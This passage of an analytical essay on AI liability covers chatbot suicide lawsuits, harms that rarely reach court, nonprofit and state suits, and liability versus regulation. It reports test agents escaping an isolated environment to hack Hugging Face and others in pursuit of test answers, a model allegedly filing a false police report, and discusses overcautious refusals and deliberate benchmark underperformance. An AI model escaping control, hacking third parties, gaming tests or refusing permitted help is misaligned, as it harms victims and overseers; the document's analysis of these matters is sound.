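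A duty to detect users who are planning violence could produce far more false alarms than correct ones. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Suppose one user in a million is planning violence, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in a thousand. It would find 891 dangerous people and wrongly flag about 900,000 others. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but only by reading many private conversations. A narrower duty, limited to cases in which an employee has already seen a specific threat against a named person, would avoid most of these false alarms and intrusions on privacy.

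Adams's estate has a stronger argument because it alleges that ChatGPT made the danger worse. This design claim doesn't depend on a duty to report a danger that arose elsewhere. California has let bystanders sue over defective products since 1969. The economic case for liability is also strong, because victims who never used the chatbot can't put pressure on its developer by cancelling a subscription.

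### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Character.AI have both made large changes since the first suits, though each company was also under other pressure when it made them.

| Change | Suits at the time | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | None over a death | Users' complaints and press coverage |
| OpenAI introduces parental controls, September 2025 | Raine, filed in August | A letter from 44 attorneys general, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing |
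| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Garcia, filed in October 2024, and later suits by other families | The same inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill |
| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Raine and the seven November 2025 suits | Newer models that most users already preferred |

Parental controls followed the suit most closely. OpenAI announced them a week after the Raines sued and introduced them before the end of September. They let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and receive an alert if it detects distress. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that on the day of the suit, OpenAI said it was already developing better ways to detect distress. The company was responding to new research on how chatbots answer questions about suicide. The lead author, Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND, called for "guardrails." Some of the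 work had therefore begun before the suit, although the suit may have sped it up.

OpenAI also began to fix its testing before the Raines sued, publishing the results for longer conversations on August 7, 2025, nearly three weeks before their suit. Garcia's case was already public and may have influenced OpenAI, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The clearest case of a change without a death suit is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because users found its flattery absurd.

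The case for crediting litigation is somewhat stronger with Character.AI. The company announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia sued, and more in December 2024, days after two more families sued. But the strictest step, ending open-ended chats for minors, came a year after Garcia sued, five months after her suit survived the motion to dismiss, and one day after senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In explaining that step, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

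Meta was not a defendant in either family's case, but in August 2025 it began training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers, after Reuters exposed its internal rules and a senator opened an investigation. This rough comparison suggests that publicity and political pressure can produce such changes without a death suit against the company.

The lawsuits contributed to these pressures, however. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025, and their complaints gave reporters and legislators detailed accounts of conversations that would otherwise have stayed on two teenagers' phones. Although no jury had yet ruled on the problem, the suits drew attention to it, which probably mattered more than the damages that companies expected to pay.

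The Raines' lawyers and OpenAI disagree about how much the changes achieve. The lawyers call the parental controls cosmetic because parents have to find them and switch them on, and they cite a Washington Post reporter who got around the controls within minutes. They also say the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses suicide, but OpenAI says parents do receive safety notifications. OpenAI has also developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and planned a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify.

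The pending suits did not stop OpenAI from planning to loosen ChatGPT's restrictions. In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman announced that the company would "safely relax the restrictions in most cases." He said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people without such problems. The removal of GPT-4o four months later is weak evidence that the suits deterred OpenAI, since the company said that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

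### Likely distortions

Suits over deaths draw attention to the worst individual outcomes. A lawyer paid a share of the recovery will prefer to represent a dead teenager's family rather than a thousand adults whom a chatbot has made slightly lonelier or more suspicious, even if the adults' combined harm is greater. Companies may then focus on conversations that resemble the famous cases.

Advocates answer that one case can expose a fault that affects everyone. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* argues that the Raine suit could change the whole industry. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions," which lends the advocates some support. Fixing that weakness would protect many people whose conversations are nothing like Raine's. The malpractice evidence also suggests that liability for some errors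 can reduce others. But that wider benefit depends on the company repairing the general weakness, and blocking a few topics might be cheaper.

A second danger is that developers will make their chatbots refuse too much. If ChatGPT ends a conversation with a suicidal person who then finds no other help, the family will have trouble blaming the refusal. But if it continues and gives a harmful answer, the transcript may become evidence. OpenAI's instruction not to quit a conversation had a sensible purpose, because a flat refusal can feel like rejection to someone asking for help.

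The plaintiffs reply that a chatbot can stop a conversation without abandoning the user. Their lawyers cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT say it is not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. That rule is reasonable when someone is in immediate danger, but it would be a poor one for a teenager who wants to understand a friend's death. A jury that sees only fatal conversations will not learn how often ordinary ones end badly because the chatbot refused.

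Liability also gives companies a reason to watch their users. The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the flags triggered no intervention. If accurate, this is strong evidence, because it suggests that OpenAI could have acted without any new technology. When a developer scans messages and doesn't act, its records will help the plaintiff. It can respond by acting on more alerts, with more notifications and human reviewers, or by scanning less so that it knows less.

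Supporters of these suits can answer that the scanning already happens, and that parents have a better claim than advertisers to know what is found. Letting adults choose their own trusted contact also avoids the worst intrusion. That approach doesn't work for teenagers, some of whom turn to a chatbot because they are afraid of their parents.

Finally, lawsuits penalize developers for harm without rewarding them for the people their chatbots help. Suppose ChatGPT persuades 1,000 people a year to seek treatment and makes matters worse for ten. OpenAI could owe damages to ten families and would receive nothing for the 1,000. A cautious company might then have its chatbot avoid such conversations altogether, even though they do far more good than harm.

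The usual reply is that customers already pay for the benefits, and that a hospital can't excuse a careless death by pointing to the patients it cured. If OpenAI could have protected the ten without losing the 1,000, it should pay. But a subscription fee is very small compared with the value of a life saved, and many users pay nothing. Under the risk-benefit test, the company can at least cite the people it helped in its defense. That evidence is irrelevant under the consumer expectation test, so developers have good reason to fight hardest over which test the jury will use.

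## Harms that no plaintiff brings to court

The families suing over chatbots have an obvious injury and usually a chat transcript. In many other AI failures, nobody has both a loss worth suing over and the means to prove it.

### Incidents and court opinions

Yu and Hutson measured this gap by comparing their 559 federal court opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures and misuse. Their counts imply that the database held 988 incidents when they copied it in March 2026.

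| Type of harm | Share of incidents | Share of court opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 0.2% (nearest match) | 28.8% |
| System failures and safety problems | 26.4% | No clear counterpart |
| Discrimination | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Disinformation and mass surveillance | 8.5% | No clear counterpart |
| Privacy | 7.7% | 9.2% |

The court percentages use 469 opinions as the base, but the imbalance appears whichever base is used. If all 559 opinions are counted, intellectual property's share falls to 24.2%. However, 217 of the 559 involve AI only as a tool in the litigation itself, such as when a party filed papers written by a chatbot. Excluding those leaves 342 opinions, of which 39% concern intellectual property and 6% concern discrimination.

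Some of the difference between lawsuits and incident databases comes from how people record harms. A developer that copies half a million books creates half a million potential claims but perhaps one news story, and few people would report the copying as an AI failure. Lawsuits over system failures can also be classed as something else. Yu and Hutson classed as harmful conduct a case in which the plaintiffs accused the railway company Norfolk Southern of relying on AI to monitor its track instead of on physical safety measures such as fences. An incident database might well call that a system failure.

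The study also covers only federal courts, so it misses the ChatGPT cases in California's state courts. The researchers searched the first ten pages of each opinion for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning," and would have missed a ruling that used only the word "algorithm." Suits that settle early often produce no opinion. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, assigned most of the labels, although two people checked 50 cases and mostly agreed with its labels. One person matched the incident categories to the legal ones.

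The percentages are therefore rough, but these errors would have to be very large to hide anywhere near as much safety litigation as copyright litigation. Yu and Hutson first listed "safety and certification" as a likely topic, then dropped it because they found no case that fit.

### What stops a claim

The federal rule on concrete injury comes largely from *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers and had sent the false label to businesses for 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 people recover damages. It rejected the claims of the other 6,332, whose files contained the same mistake but had not been sent to businesses. Someone exposed to a dangerous flaw in an AI model but not yet hurt by it is in much the same position as the 6,332.

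The Court left room for an injunction when future harm is imminent and substantial, but the harm has to threaten the plaintiff in particular, which is hard to show when it falls on everyone in a state. In 2025 an AI safety advocate in Hawaii asked a federal judge to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures. He argued in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that AI endangered Hawaii's professional jobs and could misuse its culture and language. The judge found that he lacked standing but let him rewrite four of his five claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI Inc* (2025).

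Developers also use standing to defeat claims that look much more conventional. The news site Raw Story accused OpenAI of stripping copyright information from its articles before training ChatGPT on them. OpenAI replied that the publisher lacked standing to seek damages or an injunction (Loeb & Loeb, *Raw Story Media Inc. v. OpenAI Inc*, 2024), and the judge dismissed the suit. OpenAI (2025) argued in a brief to a federal appeals court that harm to people's incentives is not in itself a concrete injury. If that is right, much of the slow damage to journalism and public information will never qualify as a concrete injury.

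Lawsuits that wait for a real injury work tolerably well when the company can pay for the harm afterwards, but badly for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would benefit from a $300 million safeguard that removes the risk. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than that, so its expected liability is only $100 million. It won't buy the safeguard on financial grounds, even if every victim would sue and win.

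Other harms don't reach court because the victims can't prove what caused them. Nearly a fifth of the incidents involve fraud, scams or manipulation. A woman who sends money to a voice that sounds like her son's may never find the fraudster, let alone learn whose software produced the voice. Causation is even harder to prove for disinformation, because a voter who has read hundreds of false posts can't show which of them mattered. The voter also hasn't suffered a loss to which a court can assign a monetary value.

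Victims of discrimination sometimes have to prove intent. Yu and Hutson point out that this is exceptionally difficult when an opaque algorithm makes the decision. They overstate the barrier in employment cases, because federal law also lets workers challenge a practice for its unequal results. Derek Mobley has made such a claim against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. In 2025 a judge let him invite other applicants over 40 to join the case. The intent requirement matters more when people sue a government agency under the Constitution.

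Many companies' terms also include arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid class actions. The Supreme Court has generally enforced such bans since 2011. Hardly anyone will arbitrate a $50 claim alone, and the result usually stays private if they do. Lawyers have responded by filing thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 Judge Alsup, who later decided the authors' case against Anthropic, ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with thousands of couriers, as its own contracts required, after it had resisted doing so. Arbitration clauses generally bind only people who accepted them, so they give a developer much less protection against claims from people who aren't its customers.

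The 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what users post has ended some suits before a court examined the harm. In *Force v. Facebook*, victims of terrorist attacks and their families claimed that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to the attackers. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the law barred the claims, without deciding whether the recommendations had contributed to the attacks. The law covers information that someone else provided, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so immunity is probably a bigger reason for the lack of suits over recommendation systems than over chatbots.

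AI can make the claims in a class action more alike or less alike. When one program replaces hundreds of human decision makers, as in setting rents or sorting job applications, everyone it treats unfairly can point to the same fault. Chatbots make claims less alike, because a company that used to show every customer the same web page may now hold a different conversation with each. If the claim depends on what each customer read and believed, a judge is unlikely to certify a class.

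Some harms can be proved only for a group. Suppose a hiring program rejects 1,000 older applicants when a fair program would have rejected 900. The program wrongly rejected 100 people, but nobody can tell which 100. Each rejected applicant has a 10% chance of being one of them, far below the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases, so 1,000 separate suits could all fail. A court willing to treat the group as the victim could make the company pay for 100 lost jobs. Judges have often been reluctant to rely on statistics this way, partly because the money would go to many people who lost nothing.

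### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models ran as AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

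Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. This was close to a near miss, because hundreds of capable agents might have done more harm in two and a half days.

Hugging Face would have little trouble with the barriers that stop other plaintiffs. It has a concrete injury, a break-in that its staff had to investigate, and OpenAI has admitted that its models were responsible. Under a California law known as AB 316, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The immunity for users' posts doesn't cover a break-in, and a single company doesn't need a class action. California's computer crime law also lets the owner of a computer system sue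 an intruder for the owner's losses.

Hugging Face nevertheless preferred not to sue. In a CNN interview on July 31, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack a crime, but when asked about legal action, he said, "We don't want to." He described Hugging Face as a "tiny startup" of about 200 people that had neither the legal resources nor the will to spend its time on a lawsuit (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He also said that AI needed more collaboration and that OpenAI had been a good partner even before the attack.

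Instead of suing, Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defenses, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also asked for the full record of what the agents had done, in the name of what he called "radical transparency." OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

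The economic model predicts Delangue's choice. Hugging Face's own loss was probably a small part of $100 million, while a suit against OpenAI could cost millions and spoil a useful relationship. The most serious danger was that the next group of agents might get into a hospital or a power company, but that risk would add nothing to Hugging Face's compensatory damages.

The request for records could have served the public better than a suit. If OpenAI had published the records, other developers could have studied them, whereas in discovery they would probably have gone to Hugging Face's lawyers under a protective order. But OpenAI was free to refuse the request, and a gift of computing power would not have required it to test its models more safely.

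AI agents from OpenAI got into an Australian government health database and tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. An Anthropic model allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Most of these victims probably lost too little to justify a lawsuit, even though the incidents together suggest a serious and widespread fault.

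### Nonprofits as plaintiffs

The first suit over the attack seems to have come from an organization that the agents did not attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST is seeking no damages, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit," according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

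LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. LASST can therefore invoke the computer crime law even though it owns none of the computers the agents attacked. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, so a lawyer working on contingency would have no damages to share. But another California law lets judges order the losing side to pay the legal fees of a plaintiff who has enforced an important public right, which makes such suits possible for a nonprofit.

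On November 12, four nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the children's safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and a lawyer from LASST.

The nonprofits ask for two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of the complaint. The other would stop the companies from letting AI independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

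Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. These are building AI that improves itself, building AI at least as capable as people, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. Only the hacking plainly breaks an existing statute. For the other four, the plaintiffs need a judge to accept that the companies' work is unfair or a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

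The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the defendants. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that warns of such dangers should explain why it keeps building the technology.

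But if such statements help plaintiffs win, executives will make fewer of them, and the public will lose some of its best information about what developers fear. Securities law limits this loss, since a company selling shares has to disclose serious risks, but it doesn't require anyone to publish a research paper about them or give an honest estimate in an interview.

### Whether the nonprofits lost money or property

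Until 2004, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf without having lost anything. Some lawyers abused this by threatening thousands of small businesses, such as garages and restaurants, over trivial violations and collecting settlements. Voters then passed a measure requiring a private plaintiff to have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. The measure stopped much worthless litigation, but it also meant that no private plaintiff could use the law to sue over harms that cost nobody in particular any money.

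The nonprofits answer that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This argument would probably fail in federal court. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organization can't "spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what a defendant does. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia has also turned away the Sierra Club and three other environmental groups, which had lost government web tools they used in their advocacy. That loss affected them more directly than a hacked server affects most AI safety groups.

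California's rule is more generous. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, a doctors' group's staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that such spending can count as lost money if the practice threatened a genuine mission that the organization was already pursuing. The cost of the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

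Some of the four nonprofits are more likely to meet this test than others. The Irreplaceable Education Fund alleges that it moved resources from other work to AI risks, as the ruling requires. The Alliance for Secure AI may have a harder time because, as an AI safety group, it would have spent money on AI safety anyway. In the earlier suit, LASST has to separate the cost of responding to the attack from the cost of preparing to sue over it, which is difficult because it is an organization of legal advocates.

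The plaintiffs must also have spent the money responding to the practices they want to stop. Paying staff to help other groups protect their computers after the July attack would be a good example. The companies have not yet built AI more capable than people, so it is much less clear that a nonprofit has already spent money because of it, except on campaigning against it. The plaintiffs can probably get past an early motion on the hacking claims, when a judge assumes that their account is true. Their claims about future systems may fail, and the case for a freeze mostly depends on those claims.

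None of the companies had answered in court by November 13, but OpenAI's defense in an earlier case suggests how they may respond. When a man sued OpenAI under the same law over the use of YouTube videos in training, the company argued that he had shown no economic injury, according to Law360's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of YouTube UCL Claims, Says Injury, Conduct Lacking* (2024).

### Whether a judge could supervise a freeze

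A judge who granted the first order would need a way to decide whether one system is more capable than another. Google might train a model that is 5% better at programming and 3% worse at chemistry, or Anthropic might find a way to run an existing model at a tenth of the cost, so that customers can use ten times as many agents. A safety improvement could also violate the order, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful. The judge could choose a set of tests and forbid higher scores, but the companies would then have a reason to score badly on them.

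The second order has a similar problem. AI already writes much of the developers' code and runs many of their experiments. The judge would therefore have to specify how much a person must decide before the AI is no longer directing the research, because a company can't fairly be held in contempt of an order it doesn't understand.

California courts sometimes decline to take on regulatory oversight. In 2007 an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to police nursing home staffing levels under the Unfair Competition Law, partly because a state agency was better equipped to do it. The AI companies will probably make the same argument, but it is weaker in their case because no agency decides whether a developer may build a more capable model. The White House accord that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September calls for outside safety checks but sets no mandatory timeline or sanction, as EconoTimes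 notes.

A judge could appoint an expert to do the measuring, as Meta's settlement with the states provides for an independent auditor. But Meta agreed to its terms, and compliance with a two-hour limit is easy to measure. An expert working against five unwilling companies would need access to their most secret research, and the judge would have to resolve every disputed result.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of danger much stronger than the case for this injunction. He objects that the plaintiffs treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. People don't fully understand aircraft or medicines either, he argues, and still manage their risks. But regulators examine aircraft and medicines before anyone can sell them, so the comparison supports outside approval of new models at least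 as much as it supports letting developers continue.

A freeze would also affect people who have no lawyer in the case, including patients who might benefit from better models and anyone whom a foreign developer's less carefully built system might harm. A judge mostly hears from the two sides, while legislators can hear from all of these people and change a rule that turns out badly.

A court order could, however, slow all five developers at once, which they can't easily do themselves. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and developers that agree to slow down together risk an antitrust suit. Bot Mutiny notes that someone has already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement of that kind. A court order would avoid both problems, at least until a company outside the case caught up.

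LASST's narrower order would be far easier to supervise, because the owner of a hacked system can usually show that someone broke in, and the judge wouldn't have to measure anyone's capabilities. But it would require OpenAI to obey a law that already applies to it, without specifying any precautions, and courts often dislike such orders for that reason.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His office alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the July attack, and misled the public about how carefully it was testing them. The office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and OpenAI's talk of a rogue AI a distraction (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

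The state relies on the same Unfair Competition Law as the nonprofits, but the attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. He can also sue over a public nuisance without being its victim. His office wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's company and the foundation behind it.

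Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30, well before it sued, and OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. No private plaintiff had obtained the higher figure. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta's office complains OpenAI otherwise sent it little beyond blog posts, public material and redacted messages. A nonprofit with a few lawyers can expect more difficulty getting information than a state attorney general had.

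OpenAI has publicly argued that California singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and the safeguards it has strengthened, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The objection has some merit, since Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own after an internal audit. It is a weak legal defense, because a company that broke the law is liable even if its competitors did the same. But a court order against OpenAI alone would leave other developers free to continue as before.

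The penalty could be trivial or enormous for OpenAI, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 escapes is one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If the violations are misleading statements, and the court counts each of a million Californians who received one, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. In 2022, an appeals court accepted a count of individual communications when it upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants. OpenAI's largest exposure may therefore come from what it said about its safeguards, and a developer that had promised nothing would face much less.

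The nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns the danger itself. California courts have accepted such claims when much of the harm had yet to occur. Counties and cities sued the makers of lead paint, and the courts ordered the companies to pay for removing the paint from older homes, including homes where no child had yet fallen ill. The case began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. An AI developer would replace its models dozens of times in nineteen years, so the state would need an early injunction for the claim to prevent much harm.

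Some evidence suggests that a request for a court order can matter before a judge rules on it. Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said that it paused training of its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. The pause can't be attributed to the filing alone, because the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation and news of further hacks came out in the same month.

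All of these suits depend on someone noticing the attack. OpenAI's monitoring missed it, and the company learned of it because Hugging Face had staff who could recognize and trace an intrusion. A small charity or a town library might have noticed nothing, and then neither a private plaintiff nor an attorney general would have had a case to bring.

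## Rules that could make private suits serve the public better

A safety rule doesn't depend on someone noticing an attack. An agency could require developers to test whether their AI agents can escape, and could check the results before any agent does. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares such rules with lawsuits that follow an injury. The better choice depends on who understands the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

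### Suing afterwards or setting rules beforehand

Liability lets the firm choose its precautions, which is an advantage when the firm knows more than the government. Frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, know more about their own systems than any agency does. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, so developers may be guessing about the gravest risks too. Rules can also narrow the knowledge gap between developers and the government. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and generally to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

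Liability works badly when the harm could exceed what the firm owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a model that could cause a $100 billion disaster, and the company can choose among three levels of yearly spending on care.

| Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's expected payment | Total cost to firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $100 million | $100 million |
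| $50 million | 0.4% | $400 million | $450 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| $200 million | 0.2% | $200 million | $400 million | $20 million | $220 million |

Society does best if the company spends $200 million. But the company can never pay more than $10 billion, so it does best by spending $50 million, which leaves a disaster twice as likely. The threat of a suit does make it take some care, but no award a court could add after the disaster would change its decision, because the company would already be bankrupt.

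The largest developers are worth far more than $10 billion, though they might also cause more harm. Even ordinary litigation could strain them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) describes bankruptcy as "now in the picture" for OpenAI.

Shavell also favors regulation where a firm might never be sued for harm it causes because the losses are spread thinly, appear years later or are hard to trace. Many AI harms that never reach court fit this description, but injuries that follow saved chatbot conversations usually don't.

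Liability usually costs less to administer than inspection, because lawyers are paid only after someone is hurt, while inspectors also visit careful firms. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI because there are so few developers to inspect. The plaintiffs' side of the authors' case against Anthropic will cost roughly $48 million, which would pay 160 inspectors for a year at $300,000 each.

For catastrophes, three of the four considerations favor regulation and the fourth is weak. Liability works well when a company injures identifiable people and can pay for the harm. Shavell recommends using both, with a regulatory minimum that liability encourages firms to exceed. Meeting the minimum should not protect a firm from suits, because a firm with that protection would have no reason to do more.

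### State suits built by private firms

Public and private enforcement already mix. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI. They filed separately but share counsel, and large passages of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. They cite the age ratings of 12 and 13 that the company gave its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa adds a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

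In an April letter, *Retention of Special Counsel* (2026), the Iowa Attorney General's office asked for permission to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for a contingency fee to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. The office explained that no court had yet decided such claims and that the case would need extensive resources, including many depositions. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general was investigating the company by June.

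Florida, which sued OpenAI that month, also has a private firm as outside counsel, according to Keller Postman's *Florida Files First in the Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The same firm represented Texas in the biometric case that Meta settled for $1.4 billion. Lawyers who normally represent private plaintiffs therefore helped win a settlement that looks like a success for public enforcement over private suits.

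By hiring outside firms on contingency, a state gains lawyers it couldn't otherwise afford. In Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements* (2025), Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said that his consumer team has six or seven lawyers. He added that small states prefer contingency fees because they don't put taxpayers' money at risk. A large office may not need the help. For example, the complaint over the Hugging Face attack lists only the California Attorney General's own staff.

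The firm gains a client with unusual powers. An attorney general can investigate before suing and represent a whole state without a judge's permission, and customers' arbitration clauses don't bind the state. The fee can also be large. Bloomberg Government reports that Norton Rose Fulbright could earn up to $371 million from a Texas settlement with Google, but Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Private Law Firms Are Quietly Powering State Privacy Enforcement* describes an 11% cap in Texas that would limit the fee to about $150 million.

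A state that hires a private law firm risks adopting the firm's priorities. Douglas Gansler, a former attorney general of Maryland who now defends companies, told Bloomberg Government that law firms pitch ready-made cases to attorneys general "every day, all day." Firms paid a share of the money will look for rich defendants and may care little about anything else. Google's deal with Texas did not require it to change its business practices.

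Suppose OpenAI offers a state either $100 million, or $60 million and an independent audit of its safety tests. A firm whose contingency fee is 20% of the money would receive $20 million from the first offer and $12 million from the second, so it has reason to recommend the first even if the audit would prevent far more harm. Contingency fees don't always produce this result. Motley Rice, another plaintiffs' firm, represented states that sued Meta, and the August settlement included both an auditor and limits on teenagers' use.

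States could reduce the conflict by keeping control of settlement terms and by paying the firm for its hours when it wins changes in conduct rather than money. They could also make firms compete for the work. Oklahoma requested proposals from firms inside and outside the state before hiring two firms on contingency under the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Contract for Legal Services* (2025). The Iowa Attorney General's office said a procurement process was not feasible in its circumstances.

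Duplicate lawsuits are another problem. Counting Florida's case, OpenAI faced similar claims in nine state courts before Texas brought another case, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Several courts might reach a better answer than one, but OpenAI could also receive contradictory orders about a product that works the same way everywhere.

### Who may sue under AI laws

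Two California laws that took effect on January 1, 2026, differ on whether private parties can sue. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties from a frontier developer, up to $1 million per violation. SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, lets anyone injured by a violation sue the operator. The operator must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

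The difference makes some sense, because a user harmed because a chatbot had no procedure for a crisis is an obvious plaintiff, while a late incident report injures nobody in particular. But under SB 53, nothing happens if the attorney general is too busy or doesn't want to act.

Goldberg and Hansen argue against any private right of action in AI laws. They expect lawyers to search for technical violations that hurt nobody, as some have done under older statutes. One woman filed more than 600 suits in five years under a disability law over hotels' websites, although she had no plans to stay at the hotels. Suits under the federal law on unwanted calls and texts rose 67% in 2024, to 2,788. Goldberg and Hansen also consider new private rights unnecessary because the attorneys general of Massachusetts and Oregon have explained that existing laws on deception, discrimination and privacy already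 apply to AI.

Supporters of private rights to sue can point to how fragile public enforcement is. Texas waited more than a decade to first sue under its biometric law. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it had taken effect. EPIC, a privacy group, says the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. Existing law also requires injured people to prove a great deal. If a statute specifies what a chatbot operator must do, a jury doesn't have to decide what a careful company would have done.

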